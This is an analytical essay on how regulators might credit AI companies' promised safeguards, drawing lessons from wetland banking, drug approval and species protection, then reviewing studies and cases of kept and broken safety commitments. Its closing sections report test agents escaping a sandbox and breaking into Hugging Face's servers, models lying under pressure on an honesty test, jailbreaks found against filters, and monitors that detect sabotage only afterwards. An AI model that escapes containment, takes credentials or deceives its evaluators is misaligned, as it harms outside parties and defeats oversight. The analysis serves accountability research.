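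It is too early to measure how much the law has shortened delays, but evidence from before the law is encouraging. FDA officials who reviewed cancer drugs found that failed drugs left the market about twice as fast when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval. Differences between companies may explain part of this, since a well-organised company is more likely to start a trial early and finish it on time.

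### Wetlands that developers promised to replace

A builder who wants to fill a wetland in the United States often needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Since 1989 the national goal has been "no net loss" of wetlands, so the Corps commonly requires the builder to restore or create wetlands elsewhere. For many years it usually let the builder destroy the old wetland before anyone knew whether its replacement would work.

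Between 1993 and 2000 the US Army Corps of Engineers allowed builders to fill about 24,000 acres of wetland and required about 42,000 acres in return, according to the National Research Council's 2001 report *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act*. The Council nevertheless concluded that the programme wasn't achieving no net loss of wetlands. Builders often didn't start the required projects or didn't meet the conditions in their permits. Those conditions were often unclear about what the new wetland had to achieve, and the Corps did too little to enforce them.

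Stephen Brown and Peter Veneman published a more detailed count in the journal *Wetlands* the same year. They examined 114 replacement projects under a similar state law in Massachusetts and found that 54% didn't comply. In 22% of the cases, nobody had tried to build the wetland. Others were too small or too dry. Even the compliant projects supported different plants from the wetlands they had replaced.

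Requiring builders to supply 42,000 acres of wetland for the 24,000 they destroyed roughly discounts their promises for the chance of failure. But if only 46% of the required acres had met their conditions, as in Massachusetts, builders would have supplied about 19,000 acres, fewer than they destroyed. This is only an illustration, since a non-compliant project may still produce some wetland and Massachusetts may not be typical of the country. Still, a discount that looks cautious can be too small when the regulator doesn't know how much of what is promised gets delivered.

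The Corps had little chance of learning the rate. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 152 permit files for projects whose builders had to replace wetlands. Builders had to send monitoring reports in 89 of those cases, but only 21 of those 89 files showed that the Corps had received any.

#### Credits released in stages

In 2008 the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a new rule that requires measurable ecological standards for each project and monitoring, normally for at least five years. It also calls for financial assurances, such as a bond, to pay for repairs if a project fails. The rule favours mitigation banks, which are businesses that restore a large site and sell "credits" to builders who need to compensate for damage elsewhere.

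A bank can't sell all its credits on the day it announces the site. Regulators release them on a schedule as the bank reaches agreed milestones, and they should hold back a significant share until the wetland fully meets its ecological standards. Here is an invented schedule for a site that should eventually produce 100 credits.

| Milestone | Credits released | Total the bank may have sold |
|---|---|---|
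| The bank has protected the land and provided a bond | 15 | 15 |
| The bank has finished the digging and planting | 20 | 35 |
| Water levels have met the standard for two years | 25 | 60 |
| Native plants have met the standard after five years | 40 | 100 |

If the water never arrives, the bank can't sell the last 65 credits. Builders may already have destroyed wetlands relying on the first 35, so some credit has gone to a promise that failed. But the loss is much smaller than if all 100 credits had been released at the start, and the bond may pay for a repair. When the bank finishes digging, it also still has most of its income to earn, so it has a reason to keep working.

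In one case, the rule allows promises with less backing. In some programmes a builder pays a public body or charity, which pools the money and finds a site later. Such a programme may sell a limited number of "advance credits" before it has restored anything. It must generally acquire land and begin the physical work by the third growing season after the first sale in the area. This is a reasonable concession to organisations that can't buy land without selling credits first, but it allows damage to precede replacement by several years.

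Releasing credit in stages works only as well as the standards for each release. In a 2012 *PLoS Biology* paper, David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues compared 621 restored and created wetlands with natural ones. Even after a century, the restored sites had on average 26% less biological structure (mainly plant communities) and stored less carbon in their soil. A wetland bank could therefore meet every plant-cover milestone on schedule and still not fully replace what the permitted project destroyed.

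### Plans to save a species

Under the Endangered Species Act, the government decides whether to list an animal or plant as threatened or endangered. A listing can restrict oil drilling, logging and building, so states, companies and landowners sometimes offer to protect a species, hoping to prevent the listing. The government then has to decide whether the species is still in danger if the plan to protect it is promising.

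Judges objected to some early attempts to give credit for promises. In 1998 a federal court in Oregon rejected a decision not to list coho salmon, partly because the government had relied on future and voluntary measures. By that reasoning, an agency could credit only what people were already doing. But landowners would then have less reason to offer anything new, and some species would lose help they could have had before they became critically rare.

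In 2003 the two responsible agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, adopted a policy that falls between these positions. It covers conservation efforts planned but not yet carried out, and recent ones whose results aren't yet known. The agencies count such an effort only if it is sufficiently certain both to happen and to work.

They use separate criteria for the two parts. To judge whether an effort will happen, they look at whether the plan:

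- names the people responsible and shows that they have the legal authority, permits and money to act;
- has the approval of everyone who must sign it;
- shows that enough volunteers will take part, if it depends on them;
- includes a schedule with completion dates.

To judge whether a plan will work, reviewers ask whether it identifies the threats and explains how it will reduce them. They also look for measurable goals with dates, and for monitoring that would reveal failure and lead to changes. A plan can therefore be denied credit for either doubtful methods or a lack of committed funding, however strong it is otherwise.

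This resembles the discount model described earlier, since it separates the chance that a plan is carried out from how well it would work. But the agencies don't multiply the two and award a fraction. If a plan has a 60% chance of happening and would remove half the threat, it would get 30% credit under the model, but the agencies would probably give it none. An all-or-nothing test ignores some information about weak plans, but it prevents a long list of unlikely promises from adding up to a decision that a species is safe.

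Most of the evidence on how the policy has performed comes from individual species. In 2010 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the dunes sagebrush lizard, which lives among sand dunes in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico. By June 2012 landowners and companies had signed voluntary agreements covering more than 600,000 acres, and the Service withdrew the proposal. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. In May 2024 the Service listed the lizard as endangered, citing habitat loss from oil and gas development and from mining sand for fracking.

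Sand mining grew rapidly in the area after 2012, so a sincere plan faced threats it wasn't designed for, and not everyone necessarily broke their promises. The agreements may have protected some habitat for 12 years, and we can't tell from one reversal how often the policy fails. But the agencies had to change their answer even though they had applied a demanding test and won in court, and some of the dunes were gone by then.

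### What AI regulators could borrow

Each of these techniques has a plausible use for the filter that the invented company promises for July.

| Technique | Where the government uses it | What it would mean for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No points for plans | Defence contractors' security scores | The filter adds nothing to the company's rating until it screens real requests |
| Deferral of minor gaps only | Conditional status for contractors | The company may finish a reporting tool after release, but not the filter |
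| Work under way before approval | Accelerated drug approval | Long-term testing of a working filter must have started before release |
| Credit in stages | Wetland banks | The company may serve 1,000 vetted users at first, and more as the filter passes harder tests |
| Separate tests of delivery and effect | Conservation plans | The company must show a budget, staff and dates, and also evidence that the design works |

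Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a confirmatory trial tests a drug that already exists, so the comparable promise in AI is to keep testing a working safeguard. A company that asked to release its model because it had started building a filter would be asking for more than the FDA gives drug companies. Even accelerated approval requires substantial evidence of the drug's early effect and a judgement that its benefits outweigh its risks.

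Staged access seems to me the most useful idea in the table, because it limits exposure to the risk as well as credit for the promise. If 1,000 vetted biologists use the model in March and the filter never arrives, the company has to keep the release small or withdraw it. It loses the income from a general release until it delivers the filter. But vetting isn't perfect, and one malicious insider among the 1,000 could still do great harm.

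All four regimes also depend on the government having something to withhold, whether a contract, an approval, a permit or a decision not to list. California's attorney general has no such power over the release of a model. The European Commission could use these techniques when it accepts a binding commitment under Article 93, for example by setting a date on which its acceptance lapses. Elsewhere, a large customer could write a similar condition into its contract and pay part of the price only when the filter passes its tests.

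#### Speed

A delay from January to July is slightly longer than the 180 days that defence contractors get. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced the model and rewritten its framework. Wetland monitoring takes five years or more, and the cancer drug trials often took longer. An AI regulator that copied those periods would often learn whether a promise had been kept only after the company had retired the system.

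A better deadline would depend on events as well as dates. Conditional credit for a safeguard could lapse after 30 days, or sooner if the developer makes the model more capable or opens it to a new group of users. The defence rules contain a small precedent. If the Pentagon has accepted an alternative security measure as equally effective, the contractor keeps credit for it only while there have been "no changes in the environment". In AI, that condition would stop a developer from relying on an approval given for a weaker model.

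But a developer can change software across its whole service in hours, much faster than anyone can restore a marsh, so six months may be far too generous for a filter based on known methods. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company needs to release the model before the filter is finished.

#### Unclear standards

Defence assessors check 110 requirements, most of which are fairly clear-cut, such as locking idle screens. AI developers have no comparable agreed list. Before a regulator could give points for a biological misuse filter, it would have to say which attacks the filter must stop, how often it must stop them, and how skilled the testers should be.

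In the wetland programme, vague permits let builders and officials disagree about whether a muddy field with a few reeds met the condition, and some projects that passed still performed poorly. A precise standard is also risky, because companies will build to pass the test. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said of the contractors' rules that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment only covers one moment.

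For a filter, the standard could require that testers with a month and a set budget fail to get specified kinds of help, without dictating how the filter works. The testers could update their attacks every few months while the required result stayed the same. A standard like this wouldn't work for dangers nobody knows how to measure yet, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. In those cases, the answer to the conservation policy's second question, whether there is good reason to expect the plan to work, would often have to be "no".

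#### Harms nobody can undo

The older regimes also deal with irreversible harm. A foreign government that steals a weapon design keeps it, a patient can die while taking a useless drug instead of a better one, and the extinction of a species is permanent. Some of the rules account for this. The Pentagon lets contractors put off fixing screens that don't lock when idle, but not missing logs, because it scores each gap by how much damage the gap could do.

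The rule against deferring five-point controls transfers well to AI. If a missing safeguard could let someone kill thousands of people, or let a thief copy a model's weights, a regulator should refuse to let the developer defer it. Setting aside money for repairs, as wetland banks must, would help much less, because money can pay for replanting but can't retrieve copied weights.

The way these agencies learned is harder to apply to AI. Congress gave the FDA its new power 30 years after the first accelerated approvals, and the wetland rule came 19 years after the government adopted its goal. In both cases, officials could measure how often promises fell through and adjust the rules, while each failure did limited damage. Regulators of the most dangerous AI models can't safely learn that way if one failure might cause a pandemic. They would have to start with the strict version of the rule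 and relax it for safeguards whose absence turns out to do little harm.

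## What studies of kept and broken commitments found

The officials who ran the wetland and drug programmes could eventually count how many promises were never kept, but nobody has done this for AI safeguards. The closest evidence comes from four studies published between October 2025 and September 2026. They cover public proof that companies acted, the wording of their promises, later changes to that wording, and experts' opinions of each company as a whole.

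### Public proof

The 16 companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments made eight promises, on subjects such as testing, watermarking and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one. A company earned a point only if public documents supported it. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

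The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That 17% reflects what companies had published about their security, so it doesn't mean they were breaking five-sixths of their security promises. A company could guard its weights closely and still score zero because it had published nothing about how. It might have a good reason, since a detailed description of its defenses can help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

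The method can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, largely because half of them made no audio or image models and were counted as keeping the promise even though they had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them.

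The study measures only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Its individual scores are out of date, because developers have replaced the models it covered and California now requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Some companies that disclosed nothing about this in 2024 now have to. But outsiders still can't see much of what they would need to check. In its index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it.

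### Promises too vague to break

If a company's promise is unclear, even full disclosure won't show whether the company kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

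SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each of the 65 criteria. For example, if one framework scored 75% on audits and 0% on thresholds, and another scored 0% on audits and 50% on thresholds, they would average 37.5% and 25%, but a framework that copied the better answer on each would average 62.5%.

Companies could therefore promise much more than they do without inventing anything new. But one company might not be able to keep all of those promises at once. The best answer to 16 of the 65 criteria came from companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leaders, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict safeguards. SaferAI also accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third.

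The most important finding for promised safeguards is that companies often word them vaguely. No framework scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attacks may succeed. In many frameworks, the company wrote instead that it "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate". If a company promises an "appropriate" filter by July and installs a keyword filter that stops four attacks in ten, nobody can prove that it broke its word. SaferAI concludes that such language makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

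Vague promises also distort any attempt to count broken ones. Only a firm promise can be counted as broken, so the company with the vaguest framework may end up with the cleanest record. SaferAI could cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card (the usual document for reporting test results) as a broken promise only because xAI had committed to sharing those results.

### Changes that readers miss

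A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments, including new ones. Zhu treated a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

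For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. Suppose a company postpones its filter from July to December. If it gives the new date in its changelog, it has announced the change. If it writes only that it "updated its timetable for safeguards", it has partly announced the change. If it doesn't mention the subject there, the change is silent.

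The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two versions:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's small revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 contained five material changes. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so a careful reader could find all five, and the rate of unannounced changes was zero. Zhu then looked only at Anthropic's two written summaries, where the company announced three of the changes, partly announced one and left out one. The strict rate, which counts the partly announced change as unannounced, is then 40% (2 of 5), and the lenient rate is 20% (1 of 5).

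In eight of the twelve main comparisons, the developer had published some account of its changes, though never a redline. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The unannounced share was 30% by the lenient measure and 64% by the strict one, which also counts partly announced changes. The other four comparisons were all of xAI's framework. xAI published no account of those revisions, so Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for them, and the overall figures exclude the developer that explained least.

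On the strict measure, developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers usually mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment but were less likely to say that they had weakened it. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a numerical benchmark from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, but its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

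A longer explanation didn't seem to help much, but a longer list of specific changes did, although eight comparisons are too few to be sure. A company can honestly explain why it rewrote its framework without listing what it changed. The rate also didn't fall after January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material changes. It was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones.

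#### How far to trust the coding

Zhu is the study's only author and relied heavily on AI. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disagreements and knew which result would support the argument. No other person coded the documents independently.

The models agreed closely with Zhu about whether a commitment had materially changed, but much less about whether the developer had announced the change. In one check, their agreement on this second question fell below the level researchers normally want even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate is safer to quote because it moved only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

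Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote some of the frameworks that Claude classified. This potential conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the main result on the direction of changes. Across all developers, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. Without Anthropic's documents, the figure is 67%.

### Grades and the retreat from pausing

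The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the text of frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

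Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also reports that the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to release systems only with suitable safety measures.

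Anthropic came first despite this retreat, and got a B− for its safety framework. A grade therefore doesn't measure how many promises a company has kept, because good research or thorough testing can make up for a withdrawn pledge.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the controls they need. A hospital or bank might put its own filter on a Mistral model, which the index would never record, but another user might add nothing, and Mistral's promise would not protect the people that user could harm.

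The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones. People can still disagree about whether a particular change is a retreat. Meta used to say that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now says that it may deploy one, but only with strong evidence that tested safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. Zhu counts this as a weakening, which is fair because Meta now conditionally allows what it used to rule out, though the new rule still bars release without that evidence.

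### The odds that a promise survives

The 75% figure is a share of only the commitments that changed. Zhu's counts for the twelve comparisons add up to 536 commitments in the earlier versions. Developers left 230 of them materially unchanged, strengthened 76, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 230. That last group is 43% of all the commitments, so 57% came through a revision at least as strong as before.

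The average hides very large differences between revisions:

| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 41 | 30 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 52% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% |
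| All twelve comparisons | 536 | 230 | 43% |

A promise can apparently remain in a document through several minor updates and then disappear when the company rewrites the whole document. The 43% figure also probably overstates the danger from a typical revision, because it leaves out the five revisions that Anthropic published with redlines. Zhu traced one of those five separately and found that the company had weakened only four of 60 existing commitments.

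A promise that must survive two major rewrites before it comes due has worse odds. If 57% of commitments survived each rewrite, and surviving one didn't affect the chance of surviving the next, about 32% would survive both (0.57 × 0.57). This is a simplification, because a commitment that a company has already defended once may be safer the next time, and a burdensome one may be at greater risk every time.

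All four leading companies in the index weakened their pledges to pause, which are among the most demanding promises a developer can make. Anyone deciding how much to discount the July filter should therefore look at what happened to similarly demanding promises rather than rely on the overall average.

Some of these studies share evidence, so they are not four independent confirmations of the same result. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on frameworks, although its own panel did the grading. SaferAI, Zhu and the institute also read many of the same documents. When they agree that developers have loosened their commitments, they are partly describing the same few revisions.

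The 52% from Wang and colleagues should not replace the invented 70% used for the July filter, because it differs from the chance that a company delivers what it promises. Wang and colleagues counted some promises as broken because the company said nothing about them, and others as kept because they never applied. Many of the White House commitments also concern continuing activities, such as sharing information, rather than safeguards that have yet to be delivered.

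The survival rate tracks whether a commitment's wording lasts, not whether the company delivers a working safeguard. The studies support substantially discounting promised safeguards for the risk that a company will change its written commitments, but they don't show how much to discount them for the risk of late or failed delivery.

### Why none of them measures whether a safeguard works

Suppose Company A firmly promises a filter for July and never builds it, but leaves the promise in its framework. Company B runs a filter that has passed demanding tests but publishes nothing about it. The four studies' methods would treat the two companies roughly as follows.

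| Study | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No point, unless it publicly claims to have the filter | No point |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Credit for a firm promise | No credit |
| Zhu | One commitment, unchanged | Nothing to trace |
| Future of Life Institute | Some credit for its framework | Little credit, unless the filter improves its benchmark results |

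Company B's users are much safer, but Company A would do at least as well in three of the four studies, and perhaps in all four. The research isn't at fault, because SaferAI states that it assesses whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company carries it out well, and Zhu set out to measure changes in texts.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring results, because its grades for current harms draw on benchmarks that test how models respond to dangerous requests, among other things. Those tests can show that a model refuses many such requests, but not whether a particular filter would stop a patient attacker. The institute describes benchmark performance as a floor rather than a full picture.

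The experts depend largely on what companies report about their safeguards. In the evidence sheet for its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards, while its latest model had refusal training, real-time monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts. This usefully separates what the company had promised from what it said it was running, but the institute can't independently verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

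A study of whether developers deliver promised safeguards would list the safeguards and their due dates, check on each date whether the safeguard was running, and then pay skilled people to attack it. It would need access that developers rarely give outsiders, and enough promises with specific dates to form a sample.

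## What developers did when safeguards were not ready

Nobody has run that study, so the best evidence on whether developers deliver promised safeguards comes from a few cases in which a safeguard was due and the public learned something about what was in place. Most of that information came from the developers, and most of the rest came from their critics.

### Anthropic turns on ASL-3

In October 2024 Anthropic published what it called "non-binding" plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop novices from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it said these safeguards were already running. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them in enough detail to compare them with the plans.

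| Planned in October 2024 | Reported at launch in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Filters that check questions and answers in real time | Running, but only for biological weapons at first |
| Slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards | Running |
| A rapid response when someone gets past the filters | A process for fixing weaknesses within days to weeks, and a bug bounty to find them |
| Adjusted filters for vetted partners | A verification system that exempts approved organisations from some blocks |

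Anthropic delivered all four in some form. The filters were deployed on the first day, and testers had at least partly verified them. Outsiders had attacked the filters before launch, while the filters were protecting an older model. They and other testers found a few jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes.

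Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls against the theft of model weights. One of them, a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, hadn't appeared in the October plan. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes an hour. A thief would need 100 hours to copy them, which gives the security team about four days to notice. Anthropic called its limit "preliminary" and said it expected to tighten it over time, so this safeguard was partly a promise even at launch.

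Anthropic turned on these protections without establishing that Opus 4 needed them. However, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan told *TIME* the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic had decided after its previous launch to apply the protections early, so that it could refine them before they became necessary. It also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

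The security promise is harder to assess because Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from its security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Meeting the new standard at launch doesn't show whether Anthropic had met the old one and considered it excessive, or had fallen short and lowered the standard to match the security it had.

Critics later disputed whether Anthropic met even the new standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff, so the company must still protect its weights from employees of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic's policy does not fully define "insiders". The filters are therefore good evidence that a developer can keep this kind of promise, while the security controls are weaker evidence.

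Anthropic has kept some less demanding promises too. By April 2026, less than six weeks after introducing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Neither put a new safeguard on a model. The company has also admitted to small failures, such as finishing one round of tests three days late in 2024. That is some reason to trust its reporting, although a three-day delay is much easier to admit than a missing safeguard.

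### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. As worded, the framework required safeguards at that level against both misuse and the model's own misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes safeguards against misuse that were already running: refusal training, automated monitoring that could block dangerous exchanges, penalties for abusive accounts and identity checks for some users. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its own testers found needn't delay the release and said it would fix them. It reasoned that most attackers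 would struggle to find such methods and that its other safeguards would catch those who succeeded. The decision relied mainly on deployed safeguards, but also on a promise to repair one of them.

OpenAI had less in place against misbehaviour by the model. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could detect sabotage but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. Because of this gap, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

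OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped tests of autonomous work.

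The rule OpenAI says it intended is reasonable, because a model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to sabotage its developer. But OpenAI handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had High hacking ability. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, yet it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that the other safeguards weren't needed. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have had to add those safeguards or wait.

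The timing also counts against OpenAI, which explained its intended meaning after it had decided to release the model, in a document published with it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. A regulator that applied the same principle to safety frameworks would give developers a reason to resolve ambiguities before a launch. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version of its framework, but it doesn't appear to have published one in the ten months since.

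No regulator or court has publicly decided who was right. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions.

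### xAI's honesty limit

xAI had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. In February 2025 it published a draft made up largely of placeholders. The more complete version came out in August, six months after the deadline, as Gallagher recounts in an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company promises.

The August framework did set an unusually clear limit on releases. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state something it doesn't believe. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

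That defence would be stronger if the framework had exempted coding models before the release. It has some logic, because a tool that completes lines of code has fewer chances to deceive anyone in conversation. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that acts on a computer, and a coding agent that lies about what it has changed could do real damage.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. On an invented test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score near 50% by a point or two, so a result this close says little about whether the model is really on the safe side. A better rule would require a margin, for example by treating anything above 45% as a failure.

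Critics could catch the breach only because xAI had published a number. A promise of "appropriate" honesty would have hidden it.

Google faced a similar dispute over testing. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. To Gallagher, this suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The additional tests may have been thorough, but during that week users had no published results to judge them by.

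### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic had not reached a deal because it didn't believe the contracts it had seen would uphold its limits on surveillance and weapons.

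OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A complete ban, by contrast, would apply even if the department changed its policy. To keep its broader promise, OpenAI relies largely on safeguards it operates itself. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own filters, and has security-cleared employees working with the government.

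OpenAI described much of this in the future tense, saying the arrangement "will enable" it to check independently that nobody crosses its limits and that it "will have" engineers helping the government. The announcement gave no date by which the filters had to be running and no standard they had to meet. Because the network is classified, the public is unlikely to learn from later tests when the filters started running or what standard they met. OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. This suggests it thought they were ready by February, but outsiders have only OpenAI's statements to go on.

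Operating a safeguard has an advantage over relying on a contractual ban. If the Pentagon broke the ban in secret, OpenAI might never find out, whereas a working filter could block the request at once. OpenAI also keeps full control of its filters, so it can improve them without renegotiating the contract.

But a filter can screen only the conversation. If an analyst asks a model to match phone records to names, whether that is lawful can depend on whose records they are and what authority the analyst has, and the model may be unable to check either. Keeping the models in the cloud makes it harder to build them into a weapon, but a connected weapon could in principle receive instructions from a remote model. Because OpenAI controls its filters, it can also weaken them without the public knowing.

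Two days after the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added contract language saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. This gave one of OpenAI's three limits firmer support in the contract, although what counts as "intentionally" is open to dispute.

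OpenAI also says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules change. But in the passages OpenAI published, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited by date. The clause on human control refers to what law, regulation or policy "requires", which the government could read as including later changes. If OpenAI's interpretation is wrong, its own safeguards will have to provide more of the protection.

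### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased models could hack. The models got out of their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with passwords and other credentials. They also reached other companies' systems, including those of a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't affect OpenAI customers' data.

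There had been warnings for weeks. The 27 June entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff on duty decide that the test needn't stop |
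| 5 July | The security team opens an incident and makes repairs, after which testing resumes |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible |

In this account, OpenAI found the attack through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. This conflicts with the other account attributed to OpenAI, in which it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents had been inside the servers for about a week before OpenAI acted.

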